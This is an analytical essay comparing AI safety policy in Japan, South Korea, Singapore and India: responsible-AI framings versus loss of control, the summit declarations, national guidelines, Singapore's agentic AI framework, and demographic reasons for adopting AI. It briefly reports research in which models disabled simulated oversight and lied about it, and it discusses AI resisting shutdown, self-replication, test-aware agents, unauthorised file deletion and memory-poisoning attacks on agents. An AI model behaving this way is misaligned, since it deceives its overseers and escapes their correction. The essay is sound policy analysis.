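# Responsible AI and Catastrophic Risk in the AI Safety Work of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

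## Two ways of describing AI risk

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to foresee, test for and prevent harm from artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about which harms matter most. Some start with harm that AI systems already do, such as fraud and discrimination, and ask when people are justified in relying on these systems. Others start with what more capable systems might do, which at worst includes escaping human control and killing everyone. Governments and researchers in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India have written mostly about trust, present harm and economic benefit, and much less about loss of control or extinction. This may reflect what they believe or only what they choose to write, and distinguishing the two requires some terminology.

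### Responsible AI and present harms

Responsible AI, in its narrower sense, calls for AI to be fair, transparent, accountable and reliable, mostly in particular uses such as lending, hiring or medical diagnosis. A system is trustworthy if it has the qualities, such as reliability and fairness, that justify relying on it, whether or not it is popular. Present harms are the damage that deployed AI already does, such as fraud, deepfakes (fabricated audio, images or video of real people), discrimination and unsafe advice.

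Some academics use "responsible AI" far more broadly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use it for all technical and social efforts to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial, including work on catastrophic risk. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) likewise includes researchers of both immediate impacts and existential threats in one Responsible AI community. So when a government promises responsible AI, the phrase alone does not show whether the promise covers catastrophic risk.

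Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how far apart the research communities are, using 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety. Only the ethics papers used terms such as injustice, recourse and facial recognition, and only the safety papers mentioned catastrophic risks or backdoor attacks. Yet both groups worked on opaque models, faulty benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The researchers used a language model to classify the full texts, and it labelled 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics. The classification is rough, and the researchers' own scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's, coming closer after they had read its explanations. But only a very large error would change the finding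 that most papers are disengaged.

When the communities meet, they often argue about priorities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a "distraction argument" that attention to unlikely but enormous future harms draws talent and money away from helping people AI is already hurting, often in marginalised groups. According to the paper, safety researchers treat aligning AI with human aims as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

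### Catastrophic risk, loss of control and extinction

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Each of these can happen without the others. A chatbot that helps a terrorist with a pathogen, for example, is being misused, but it is still doing what its user wants. Extinction risk, the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans, is the extreme case.

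Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily correct or stop them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, define it more narrowly, as systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities but were improving in the relevant areas. They also reported that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch the danger.

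Definitions of loss of control conflict. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared them and found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves room for recovery, while several other texts define it as having no clear path back. A US Senate bill is broader still and lists behaviour contrary to a system's instructions as a form of loss of control. Stix and colleagues proposed a scale with two axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as extinction would be. Stix and colleagues offer these boundaries as rough guides.

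People also disagree about when governments should act, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave its people exposed. Someone who writes only about present harms has in effect taken a position on this dilemma, perhaps without meaning to.

### Emphasis and belief

A framing is the choice of which harms, causes and remedies a text presents as the problem of AI safety. It affects risk salience, meaning how readily a risk comes to mind and how much attention it gets. Salience differs from how probable people think a risk is, so a government can fear catastrophe and still write about trust.

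The clearest example is the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which all four countries joined. Its signatories called for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" and, a few paragraphs later, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems of control. Singapore did something similar in July 2026 with its AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The subtitle refers to a "trustworthy, reliable and secure" AI ecosystem, but one chapter has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk, so the title alone is not enough to classify the document.

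Japan's official advice shows the same mixture. Hiroki Habuka, a research professor of law at Kyoto University and a former official of Japan's economy ministry, described this advice in *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025), a discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In February 2025, an expert committee under Japan's Cabinet Office recommended that the country rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary effort by companies. The committee also listed the use of AI to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and with computer viruses, among the threats to national security.

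A policy can also seem more concerned with severe risk than it is. In 2024 Japan's ruling party proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. Tagui Ichikawa (2025) of Hitotsubashi University, in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, interprets this as an attempt to keep other countries from criticising Japan for inadequate legislation if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world.

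Even authors who concentrate on severe risks choose what to emphasize, and leaving a risk out does not mean they dismiss it. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact in the 2025 International AI Safety Report but dropped them from the 2026 edition, explaining that they wanted to complement other bodies' work on broader concerns. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, commended thresholds for dangerous capabilities and added that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness.

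### Five questions for classifying a document

Because the vocabulary is so unreliable, it helps to put five questions to a law, guideline or speech:

1. Who suffers the harm: identifiable people, such as a job applicant or a patient, or a whole population?
2. How large is the harm, and can anyone reverse it?
3. Does a user cause it, or does the AI system itself?
4. Do the authors expect it now or later?
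5. Does a duty begin when somebody puts a system to a particular use, or when a model reaches a particular capability?

The last question concerns the remedy, which may be a duty under hard law (binding rules backed by sanctions) or soft law (voluntary guidance). Capability is hard to measure directly, so some laws instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Japanese committee rejected rules based only on a model's size.

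Responsible-AI texts typically describe limited and often reversible harm to identifiable people in the present. In them, a user or deployer is usually at fault, and duties depend on how the AI is used. Texts about catastrophic risk tend to describe irreversible harm to whole populations at a later date. They include the AI itself as one possible cause, and duties depend on what the AI can do. Five cases show how well the questions separate the two kinds of text.

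| Case | Who suffers | Scale and reversibility | Cause | When | Trigger for a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down women | Individual applicants | One person at a time, perhaps thousands in all; an employer can reopen a decision | A biased tool and an employer who relies on it | Now | Use in hiring |
| A deepfake | The person it imitates and the people it deceives | From one bank transfer to an election | A user | Now | Mostly use, such as publishing it unlabelled |
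| An AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Everyone the grid serves | A city or region; power comes back, lives do not | A user, with skill from the AI | Partly now | Running a grid, or a model's hacking ability |
| An agent deletes files without permission | Its user or the user's employer | Usually small; depends on backups | The AI | Now | Use at work, or the ability to act unsupervised |
| An AI resists shutdown | Potentially everyone | No clear upper limit; hard to reverse if it succeeds | The AI | Mostly later, with laboratory precedents | Capability |

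The hiring tool clearly belongs to responsible AI, and the AI that resists shutdown belongs almost as clearly to catastrophic risk, though the evidence so far is small in scale. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted. This behavior harmed nobody, and an engineer could record it as a failure to follow instructions.

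Deepfakes are usually a present harm, but Bengio and colleagues classify AI-generated scams as malicious use, the same category as biological weapons, because in both cases a person uses a working system to cause harm. The Bletchley signatories mentioned deception twice, once among the risks of daily life and again in their concern that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could amplify disinformation. A forged voice on the telephone and a campaign that swings an election use nearly the same technique at different scales.

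An attack on the power grid fits both framings. A human attacker is to blame, which suits a text about misuse and criminal law, but the number of victims suits a text about catastrophe. Such an attack would not have to wait for future AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of 2025, criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A government could respond by tightening the security duties of electricity companies, or by requiring developers to test models for hacking ability before release. The two laws would address the same threat but appear to come from different framings.

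The agent that deletes files is the opposite case, because the AI is at fault and the damage is minor. Under the responsible-AI framing, deleting the files is a reliability failure. Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation. The Senate bill's wording might cover it as loss of control, whereas Bengio and colleagues expressly distinguish such everyday failures from loss of control. The failure's place on the scale would depend mostly on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach and what it has permission to do. If the agent had access to a power grid's control software, the same mistake could black out a city.

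### Social risks and anxiety about future general AI

Habuka, a Japanese scholar of AI governance, argues in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* that because AI draws statistical inferences from large amounts of data, it amplifies old risks more than it creates new types. If that is right, the regulators who already oversee cars, medical devices and credit should handle AI in those fields, and a single AI law adds little. His earlier slides, *AI Regulation in Japan* (2024), group some risks as technological, including misjudgment, bias and security, and others as social, including privacy, threats to democracy and use for harmful purposes.

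Ichikawa distinguishes more sharply between "real social risks" and anxiety about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Real social risks arise when people use a technology in ways that conflict with shared norms such as safety and human rights, and every new technology brings them as it spreads. AGI anxiety is the fear that today's AI will develop into something that threatens human survival. Ichikawa thinks this anxiety is peculiar to AI and typically peaks in a phase of hype just before a technology spreads. Where it is strong, it can lead to precautionary rules on development. In this account, Japan prefers soft law because it does not share the anxiety.

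The division reflects a real difference in evidence, since fraud leaves victims and court records while strict loss of control remains a hypothesis. But some risks fit neither category. The attack on the power grid is a catastrophe that requires only a capable model and a malicious user, not AGI, and the same is true of the weapons risks that the Japanese committee listed. The file-deleting agent doesn't fit either, because no user broke a social norm and the risk is not a future one. Ichikawa also names one category for "real" risks and the other for a state of mind, so by definition a future danger cannot count as real until it has happened. Finally, the division assumes a jump from ordinary AI to AGI, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that loss of control would more probably emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic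 decisions.

These objections are weaker against Habuka's version, because an attack on a power grid is an old risk that AI amplifies. His remedy is harder to defend, because existing law can punish the attacker and regulate the electricity company but may place no duty on the developer whose model supplied the skill. Existing law also has no obvious precedent for software that conceals its actions from the people who oversee it.

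### From the extinction statement to the later summits

Talk of AI catastrophe entered international politics in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) said that the harms people already experience from AI also need attention.

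The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the summit's aim as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test AI systems and develop methods for judging their risks. Japan announced its own institute in December.

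The two framings merged at the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore but not India, adopted the Seoul Declaration (2024). In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they described safety as a key element of "responsible AI innovation". India joined the other three a day later in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* instead stressed the ministerial agreement's plan for 27 nations to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons. AI companies made voluntary safety pledges at the same summit.

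The third summit, which India co-organised in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. It drew participants from more than 100 countries and produced a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Brussels Times (2025) reported that 58 countries signed the statement and that the United States and Britain did not. Habuka had the impression that leaders had become more willing to cooperate on AI's opportunities than on its risks. By March 2025 Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Britain's AI minister looked forward to seeing the second *International AI Safety Report*, which includes a section on loss of control, showcased there.

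## Trustworthiness and present harms in national guidance

Summit declarations are short and diplomatic. The four governments explain most of what they mean by responsible AI in longer, non-binding documents written for companies at home. These documents list the harms that worry officials and divide the work of preventing them between developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who put them to use. They also mention severe risks, but often only in a footnote or a single line.

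### Japan

In March 2019 the Japanese government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which rest on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Under dignity, the government rejected a society in which people depend too heavily on AI or in which somebody uses AI to control human behaviour, and said that people should use AI as a tool. It was already concerned about control, but in the sense of dependence and manipulation rather than an AI acting against its operators.

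The three values reappear in the AI Guidelines for Business, which Japan's internal affairs and economy ministries created in 2024 by merging three older sets of guidance. They issued version 1.2, *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), on 31 March 2026. Its ten guidelines cover human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. The ministries chose soft law partly because legislation lags behind technology and partly because detailed rules of conduct might hold back innovation. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 left the guidelines voluntary.

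Developers should check training data and models for bias, add guardrails and keep records that outsiders can verify. Providers, who build AI into a product or service, should protect privacy, respond to vulnerabilities and tell their customers what the system can and cannot do. Business users should keep to the uses the provider intended. Everyone should make sure humans can control the system, with as much monitoring as its nature and use require. Developers should also look for ways to minimise the risk that a robot connected to the AI becomes uncontrollable, which is closer to loss of control than the other items.

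The ministries list about 20 kinds of harm in an annex, *AI事業者ガイドライン 別添（付属資料）* (2026), and illustrate many of them with cases. A company's recruitment system learned from ten years of mostly male applications and marked down women. Criminals cloned a daughter's voice and demanded a $1 million ransom from her mother. A person died by suicide after following a chatbot's advice. The list also includes job losses, the concentration of data and profits in a few developers, and energy use.

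New provisions on AI agents and "physical AI" such as self-driving cars and warehouse robots are among the most significant changes in version 1.2, according to the law firm article in Oh-Ebashi Newsletter (2026). The ministries define an agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously towards a goal. They noted in slides prepared before the update, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), that more AI risks were turning into actual cases as both technologies spread. They now advise companies to build human judgement into these systems and to give the systems only the access they need. They also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the social ones, because deciding what counts as discrimination takes legal and ethical judgement. The annex credits Habuka's book on AI governance as one model for this classification.

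The clearest statements about control are in two footnotes to the annex. In one, the ministries expect that as agents become more autonomous, human monitoring alone may be unable to keep up with fast interactions between AI systems. They suggest studying ways for AI systems to monitor one another. In the other, they warn that an AI that connects with other AIs over the internet could become "uncontrollable" (制御不能), but they do not say how much damage might follow. They end their discussion of risk by cautioning that refusing to use AI until the risk is zero is itself a kind of risk.

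Japan endorsed stronger language in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* asks developers of the most advanced models to take eleven voluntary actions. These include testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) from theft, and publishing reports on what their systems can do. The tests should cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking ability, and the risk of models "making copies of themselves". The same list also covers bias, privacy, disinformation and the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

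Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* interpreted this as a tacit endorsement of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. That overstates the text, which asked developers to attend to the listed risks "as appropriate" and described no harm larger than one to a city, a community or a whole field of activity. Still, the risk that a model might copy itself without permission concerns the AI's own behaviour, which is an unusual subject for this kind of guidance. This risk is easy to miss in Japan's domestic guidelines. Their section for all businesses that handle advanced AI repeats the Hiroshima principles without mentioning weapons or self-replication, while the annex for developers has a part on the code itself. By March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, had filed public reports on how they follow the code.

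### South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT published national AI ethics standards in December 2020. They set out three principles (human dignity, the common good of society and the fitness of technology for its purpose) and ten requirements, including privacy, respect for diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. That month the startup Scatter Lab released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a young woman. The company withdrew it within weeks, after it made hateful remarks about minorities and users learned that the company had trained it on people's private messages. In May 2021 the government adopted a strategy for trustworthy AI.

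The Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body, then wrote a guidebook that turns the ethics standards into checks for developers. It concentrates on diversity, accountability, safety and transparency, the four requirements that engineers can test most directly. Developers who follow it assess risks over the system's whole life, check the data for bias, and document how the system reaches its results.

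The standards treat control as a matter of product safety. Under them, developers should try to give users a way to control an AI when it makes an obvious error or violates someone's rights. This would help with an agent that openly deletes files, but much less with one that hides what it is doing, because the user has to notice the problem first. The standards do not discuss catastrophe or extinction. South Korea covers the safety of its largest models in the AI Basic Act, which is binding.

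### Singapore

Singapore has revised its guidance with each generation of the technology. The Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2019 and revised in 2020, covered systems that make or support decisions about people. It recommended that organisations make those decisions explainable, transparent and fair. It also recommended that they weigh the probability and severity of harm to an individual, then decide whether a person should approve each decision, supervise from a distance or have no involvement.

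The 2024 framework for generative AI has nine parts, including ones on data, incident reporting, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Its part on safety research goes beyond present harms by recommending tests for dangerous abilities that emerge in models during training, such as autonomous replication. As in the Hiroshima code, the worry about what an AI might do by itself takes up a small part of the document.

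AI Verify, which Singapore launched in 2022 and made open-source in 2023, lets a company check its own system against eleven principles. Software tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness. For the rest, such as accountability and human oversight, the company answers questions about its procedures and supplies documents as evidence. A bank could use the fairness test to compare how often its credit model refuses creditworthy men and women. If the rates were 10% and 20%, the report would show the gap, but the bank would have to decide whether it was acceptable, because AI Verify sets no ethical pass mark. AI Verify also does not certify that a system is free of risk. A later toolkit, Project Moonshot, does similar work for large language models.

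Singapore's newest framework is for AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA updated it on 20 May. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement by the digital ministry, called it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The framework has four parts.

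### A bank's customer agent under the Singapore framework

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions, block lost cards, refund fees and send payments. It starts by asking whether an agent suits each task. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* lists the factors to weigh, including access to sensitive data, the reversibility of the agent's actions, its autonomy and the complexity of the task. The bank can unblock a card in a minute but may never recover a payment to a stranger's account abroad, so it might let the agent prepare payments but not send them.

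Next, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, the bank should give the agent only the minimum tools and data, define standard procedures, and have a way to take the agent offline if it malfunctions. The agent would therefore have access only to the records of the customer it is serving. It also needs its own identity, linked to a supervising agent or a user, so that the bank can trace every action to someone accountable. The bank should also work out how criminals might attack the agent, such as by planting false information in its memory, tricking it into misusing a tool, or taking over its privileges.

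Under the framework's second part, on human accountability, the bank has to settle who is responsible for what among its managers, its engineers, the model's developer and any outside supplier. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law points out that the bank remains legally accountable for what its agent does. Staff should approve consequential actions such as large refunds. An employee who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May update added case studies on this problem, third-party agents and multi-agent systems.

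The bank then applies technical controls. Before launch, it tests whether the agent completes its tasks, obeys the bank's policies and uses its tools correctly. It releases the agent gradually and keeps monitoring it. According to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA was also developing guidelines for testing agents, based on its existing testing kit for applications built on language models.

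The last part concerns two groups of users. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do for them and how to reach a human. Employees who use the agent in their work need training so that they can recognise its mistakes and do the job without it.

Most of the harms discussed are operational. The law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia mentions an agent that deletes a company's working code or overwhelms outside systems with requests. The AI is at fault in both cases, but the damage is usually local. In version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the heading closest to catastrophic risk is "Systemic and multi-agent risks". If many banks' agents ran on the same model and reacted to the same rumour by moving money, they could start a bank run even though each one stayed within its permissions. No single bank could solve this by adjusting its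 own agent. Japan's ministries similarly worry that shared algorithms in financial trading could make markets less stable.

Of the two main safeguards, testing relies on the agent behaving the same way before and after launch, but an agent that could recognise a test might behave differently. Tight permissions limit the damage whatever the agent is trying to do, so they are useful against severe risks as well as ordinary malfunctions.

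### India

In 2021, India's official policy think tank, NITI Aayog, set out its principles in *Responsible AI for All*: safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection of positive human values. The harms it discusses include errors that shut people out of public services and benefits. *Responsible AI for All* covers only "narrow" AI, which does particular tasks, and expressly excludes the implications of artificial general intelligence. It does not discuss extinction, and this limited scope is a better explanation for that than any judgement about how likely extinction is.

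India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. Under the guidelines, companies should obey existing law, give people a way to complain, publish transparency reports and adopt voluntary safeguards. The ministry also assigned safety work to India's AI Safety Institute. One of the guidelines' seven principles puts innovation ahead of restraint when other considerations are equal. In the foreword, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, wrote of protecting vulnerable groups from potential harm.

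India's government press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), summarised the risks in the guidelines as including "bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion, and lack of transparency". This summary makes the guidelines' framing seem narrower than it is, because they also cover malicious use, threats to national security, systemic risks and loss of control. They say loss of control may disrupt public order and safety, which is serious but far from extinction. The summary also says the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, but the guidelines are voluntary, so only another law could prohibit it.

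Another Press Information Bureau document gives the principle on putting people first, which requires that humans keep "meaningful control over AI systems wherever possible". The phrase "wherever possible" allows for systems too fast or too complex for a person to supervise, but leaves open who decides that control is no longer possible.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit three months later. Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it lasted five days and was the first of these summits to take place in the Global South. The organisers arranged it around three "sutras", or guiding principles (people, planet and progress), and seven "chakras", or pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, shared access to AI resources, and economic growth with social good.

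The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has a section on each pillar, and most sections end by noting or recognising something voluntary, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy. The pillar called "Safe and Trusted AI" in the summit's programme became "Secure and Trusted AI" in the declaration. In that section, the participants called secure and robust AI the foundation of trust and of economic benefit. They recognised industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions, "appropriate policy frameworks" and a shared library of testing tools.

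The declaration that the four governments signed in New Delhi is about access and growth. It does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety", and it does not discuss loss of control, weapons, catastrophe, discrimination or fraud. It therefore does not fit the responsible-AI framing very well. The same governments had warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, and their own guidance lists present harms at length. The declaration also does not mention the second *International AI Safety Report*, although India's minister had written a foreword to that report.

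The first published list had 89 endorsers, including China, Russia and all four countries covered here. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number at 91. The United States and Britain, which had not signed the Paris statement a year earlier, endorsed the declaration. A text with so few obligations is easy to sign, so the long list is weak evidence of what any of these governments thinks about severe risk. Some AI companies made separate pledges in New Delhi.

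### The case for putting present harms first

Apart from the summit, these governments give most of their attention to harms that AI is already causing. The argument for this is that people have observed these harms, that the harms fall on those with little protection, and that local institutions can reduce them, so a government with limited money and staff should deal with them first.

Regulators can learn from harms they can observe. The cases in the Japanese annex have victims, causes and records. An official can find out how the recruitment system came to mark down women, require a correction, and check a year later whether it worked. Nobody can do this for strict loss of control. People who put catastrophic risk first reply that learning from observed cases overlooks any disaster that can happen only once, and that even a small probability matters when the loss is large enough. If the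 chance of extinction were one in a thousand, the expected loss among eight billion people would be eight million lives. If it were one in a million, the expected loss would be eight thousand, and no one can currently show which figure is closer. The calculation is a reason to investigate extinction risk, but it doesn't establish how much of a budget that risk should get.

The second premise is about fairness. A family that loses a welfare payment through a software error may have no savings or lawyer, while the companies that profit from the software have both. People who prioritise catastrophic risks can accept this and still object that disasters harm the same people most. An engineered pandemic would probably kill more people in places with few hospitals, and extinction would also deprive future generations, who have no representatives. This is a good reply, so concern for the vulnerable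 does not by itself favour prioritising present harms. The premise also requires that someone who is certainly suffering now has a stronger claim to help than someone who might suffer later. Many people believe this, but it is a separate moral view that needs its own defence.

The third premise has the most practical force. India's financial regulators can order a lender to correct a biased credit model, but they cannot order a laboratory in California to delay a training run. For a country that mostly deploys other people's models, effort at home may prevent more harm than effort abroad. One reply is that some local measures address severe risks too. A regulator that makes electricity companies restrict what an AI agent can access protects the grid against ordinary malfunctions, criminals and an agent that resists correction. This is a better reply than the usual one, which is that governments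 can do together what none of them can do alone. Japan's part in the Hiroshima code does show that a country outside the United States and China can get self-replication onto an international list of risks, but the code is voluntary and the G7 does not penalize developers that ignore it.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if work on severe risks takes something away from work on present harms. The distraction argument claims that it does, but how far this is true depends on the work. Testing whether a model can help with pathogens takes specialists and secure facilities, and a small agency that pays for them will have less money for investigating discrimination. Adding a paragraph of guidance on uncontrollable agents costs almost nothing. The argument can justify giving present harms most of an ordinary regulator's time, but it gives no reason to leave severe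 risks out of a national document.

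## Labour shortages and national competitiveness as reasons to adopt AI

A government may also say little about severe risks because it badly wants the benefits of AI. Officials in Japan and South Korea expect to run short of workers and hope that machines will make up the difference. The Japanese, South Korean and Indian governments also want advanced AI built at home instead of renting it from abroad. These are separate aims, since a country short of nurses could buy all its AI from American companies, while one with plenty of workers may still want its own models.

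### Shrinking workforces in Japan and South Korea

Japan's working-age population (ages 15 to 64) fell from 86.6 million in 2000 to 73.1 million in 2023, and United Nations demographers expect it to fall to 53.9 million by 2050. They expect South Korea's to fall from 36.6 million in 2023 to 23.7 million in 2050. Both projections appear in *データブック国際労働比較2026* (2026), a handbook from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT).

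South Korea started ageing later but is ageing faster. Draudt-Vejares, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that it took under 25 years to go from "aging" to "super-aged", meaning that more than a fifth of its people are over 65, while France took over 140 years. South Korea's working-age population shrank by nearly 400,000 in 2025 and fell below 70% of the total for the first time (이, 2026, *잠재성장률 좌우하는 생산연령인구 비중 70% 밑으로…짙어지는 초고령사회 그늘*). *Korea's dependency ratio to rise from OECD's lowest to highest by 2048* (Jun, 2026) reports that the country now has about 45 children and older people for every 100 people of working age, the lowest ratio in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries. By 2048 it will have about 90, the highest.

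If a workforce shrinks by 1% a year for 20 years, it falls to about 82% of its original size (0.99²⁰). To produce as much as before, each remaining worker has to produce about 22% more (1/0.82). Japan's workforce is projected to shrink slightly faster than this, at 1.1% a year to 2050, and South Korea's much faster, at 1.6%.

A government could aim to keep output per person constant rather than total output. This is easier when the whole population shrinks, because fewer people share the output. The table applies both targets to JILPT's figures, assuming that the share of working-age people with jobs stays the same. It includes Germany and Italy for comparison.

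| Country | Working-age population, 2023 and 2050 (millions) | Change | Output per worker needed for level total output | Output per worker needed for level output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 36.6, 23.7 | −35% | +54% | +35% |
| Italy | 37.9, 27.1 | −28% | +40% | +22% |
| Japan | 73.1, 53.9 | −26% | +36% | +15% |
| Germany | 53.5, 44.3 | −17% | +21% | +12% |
| India | 978, 1,134 | +16% | −14% | +1% |

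Even South Korea could keep output per person level if output per worker grew by 1.1% a year. Rich countries have often achieved that with ordinary machinery and software, so this is a stronger argument for automation in general than for the most capable AI. But level output per person would not pay for rising costs. Jun reports that the Korean government expects its mandatory spending on programmes for older people to grow by 28.7% between 2026 and 2030.

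### Ageing in the case for AI

Japanese officials have linked AI to ageing for about a decade. In 2016 the government introduced Society 5.0, its vision of a society that merges the digital and physical worlds to promote growth and solve social problems. Habuka told CSIS that ageing and labour shortages had made AI essential for maintaining productivity and sustaining people's lives, and mentioned Japan's friendliness to robots as a second reason for the policy. The bill that became the AI Promotion Act included a provision that companies should strive to become more efficient by using AI.

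South Korea's planning and budget minister, Park Hong-geun, described demographic change as "a matter of survival". At a seminar in October 2026, he said the country must use technologies such as AI to address population shortfalls, and must also adapt its immigration policy.

AI is one of several remedies for labour shortages, though it may be the one that voters find easiest to accept. Immigration is already helping in South Korea. *Foreign population tops 4% as Korea grapples with aging workforce* (Lee, 2026) reports that foreign residents passed 4% of the population in 2025 and that their growing numbers offset a decline in Korean nationals. More Koreans could also take jobs. The labour ministry expects employment to start falling around 2030, but it calculated that annual growth would be 0.4 percentage points higher if women, young people and older people joined the labour force at Japanese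 rates (*Jobs to Drop Sharply From 2030*, The Asia Business Daily, 2026).

Factories in Japan and South Korea already use many robots. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) reports that in 2025 South Korea had 1,066 industrial robots in operation for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, the highest robot density in the world, while Japan had 452 and the world average was 152. Density is much lower across Asia as a whole, averaging 144 compared with 240 in the European Union, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*. Ageing is not the only cause of high robot density. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* notes that South Korea also has large electronics and car industries, which are the economy's two largest customers for industrial robots.

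### Acemoglu and Restrepo on ageing and robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared the growth of robot use in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014 to find out how much ageing contributes to it. They start from the observation that people aged 55 or under do most manual factory work. When these workers become scarce relative to older ones, their wages rise, and a robot that can replace them becomes a better investment.

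The two economists measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They included forecasts up to 2025 because a robot lasts about 12 years, so companies have to plan ahead when they buy one. When this ratio rose by 10 percentage points more in one country than in another, the first country typically added 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with an average increase of about three over the whole period. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the differences in robot adoption between countries.

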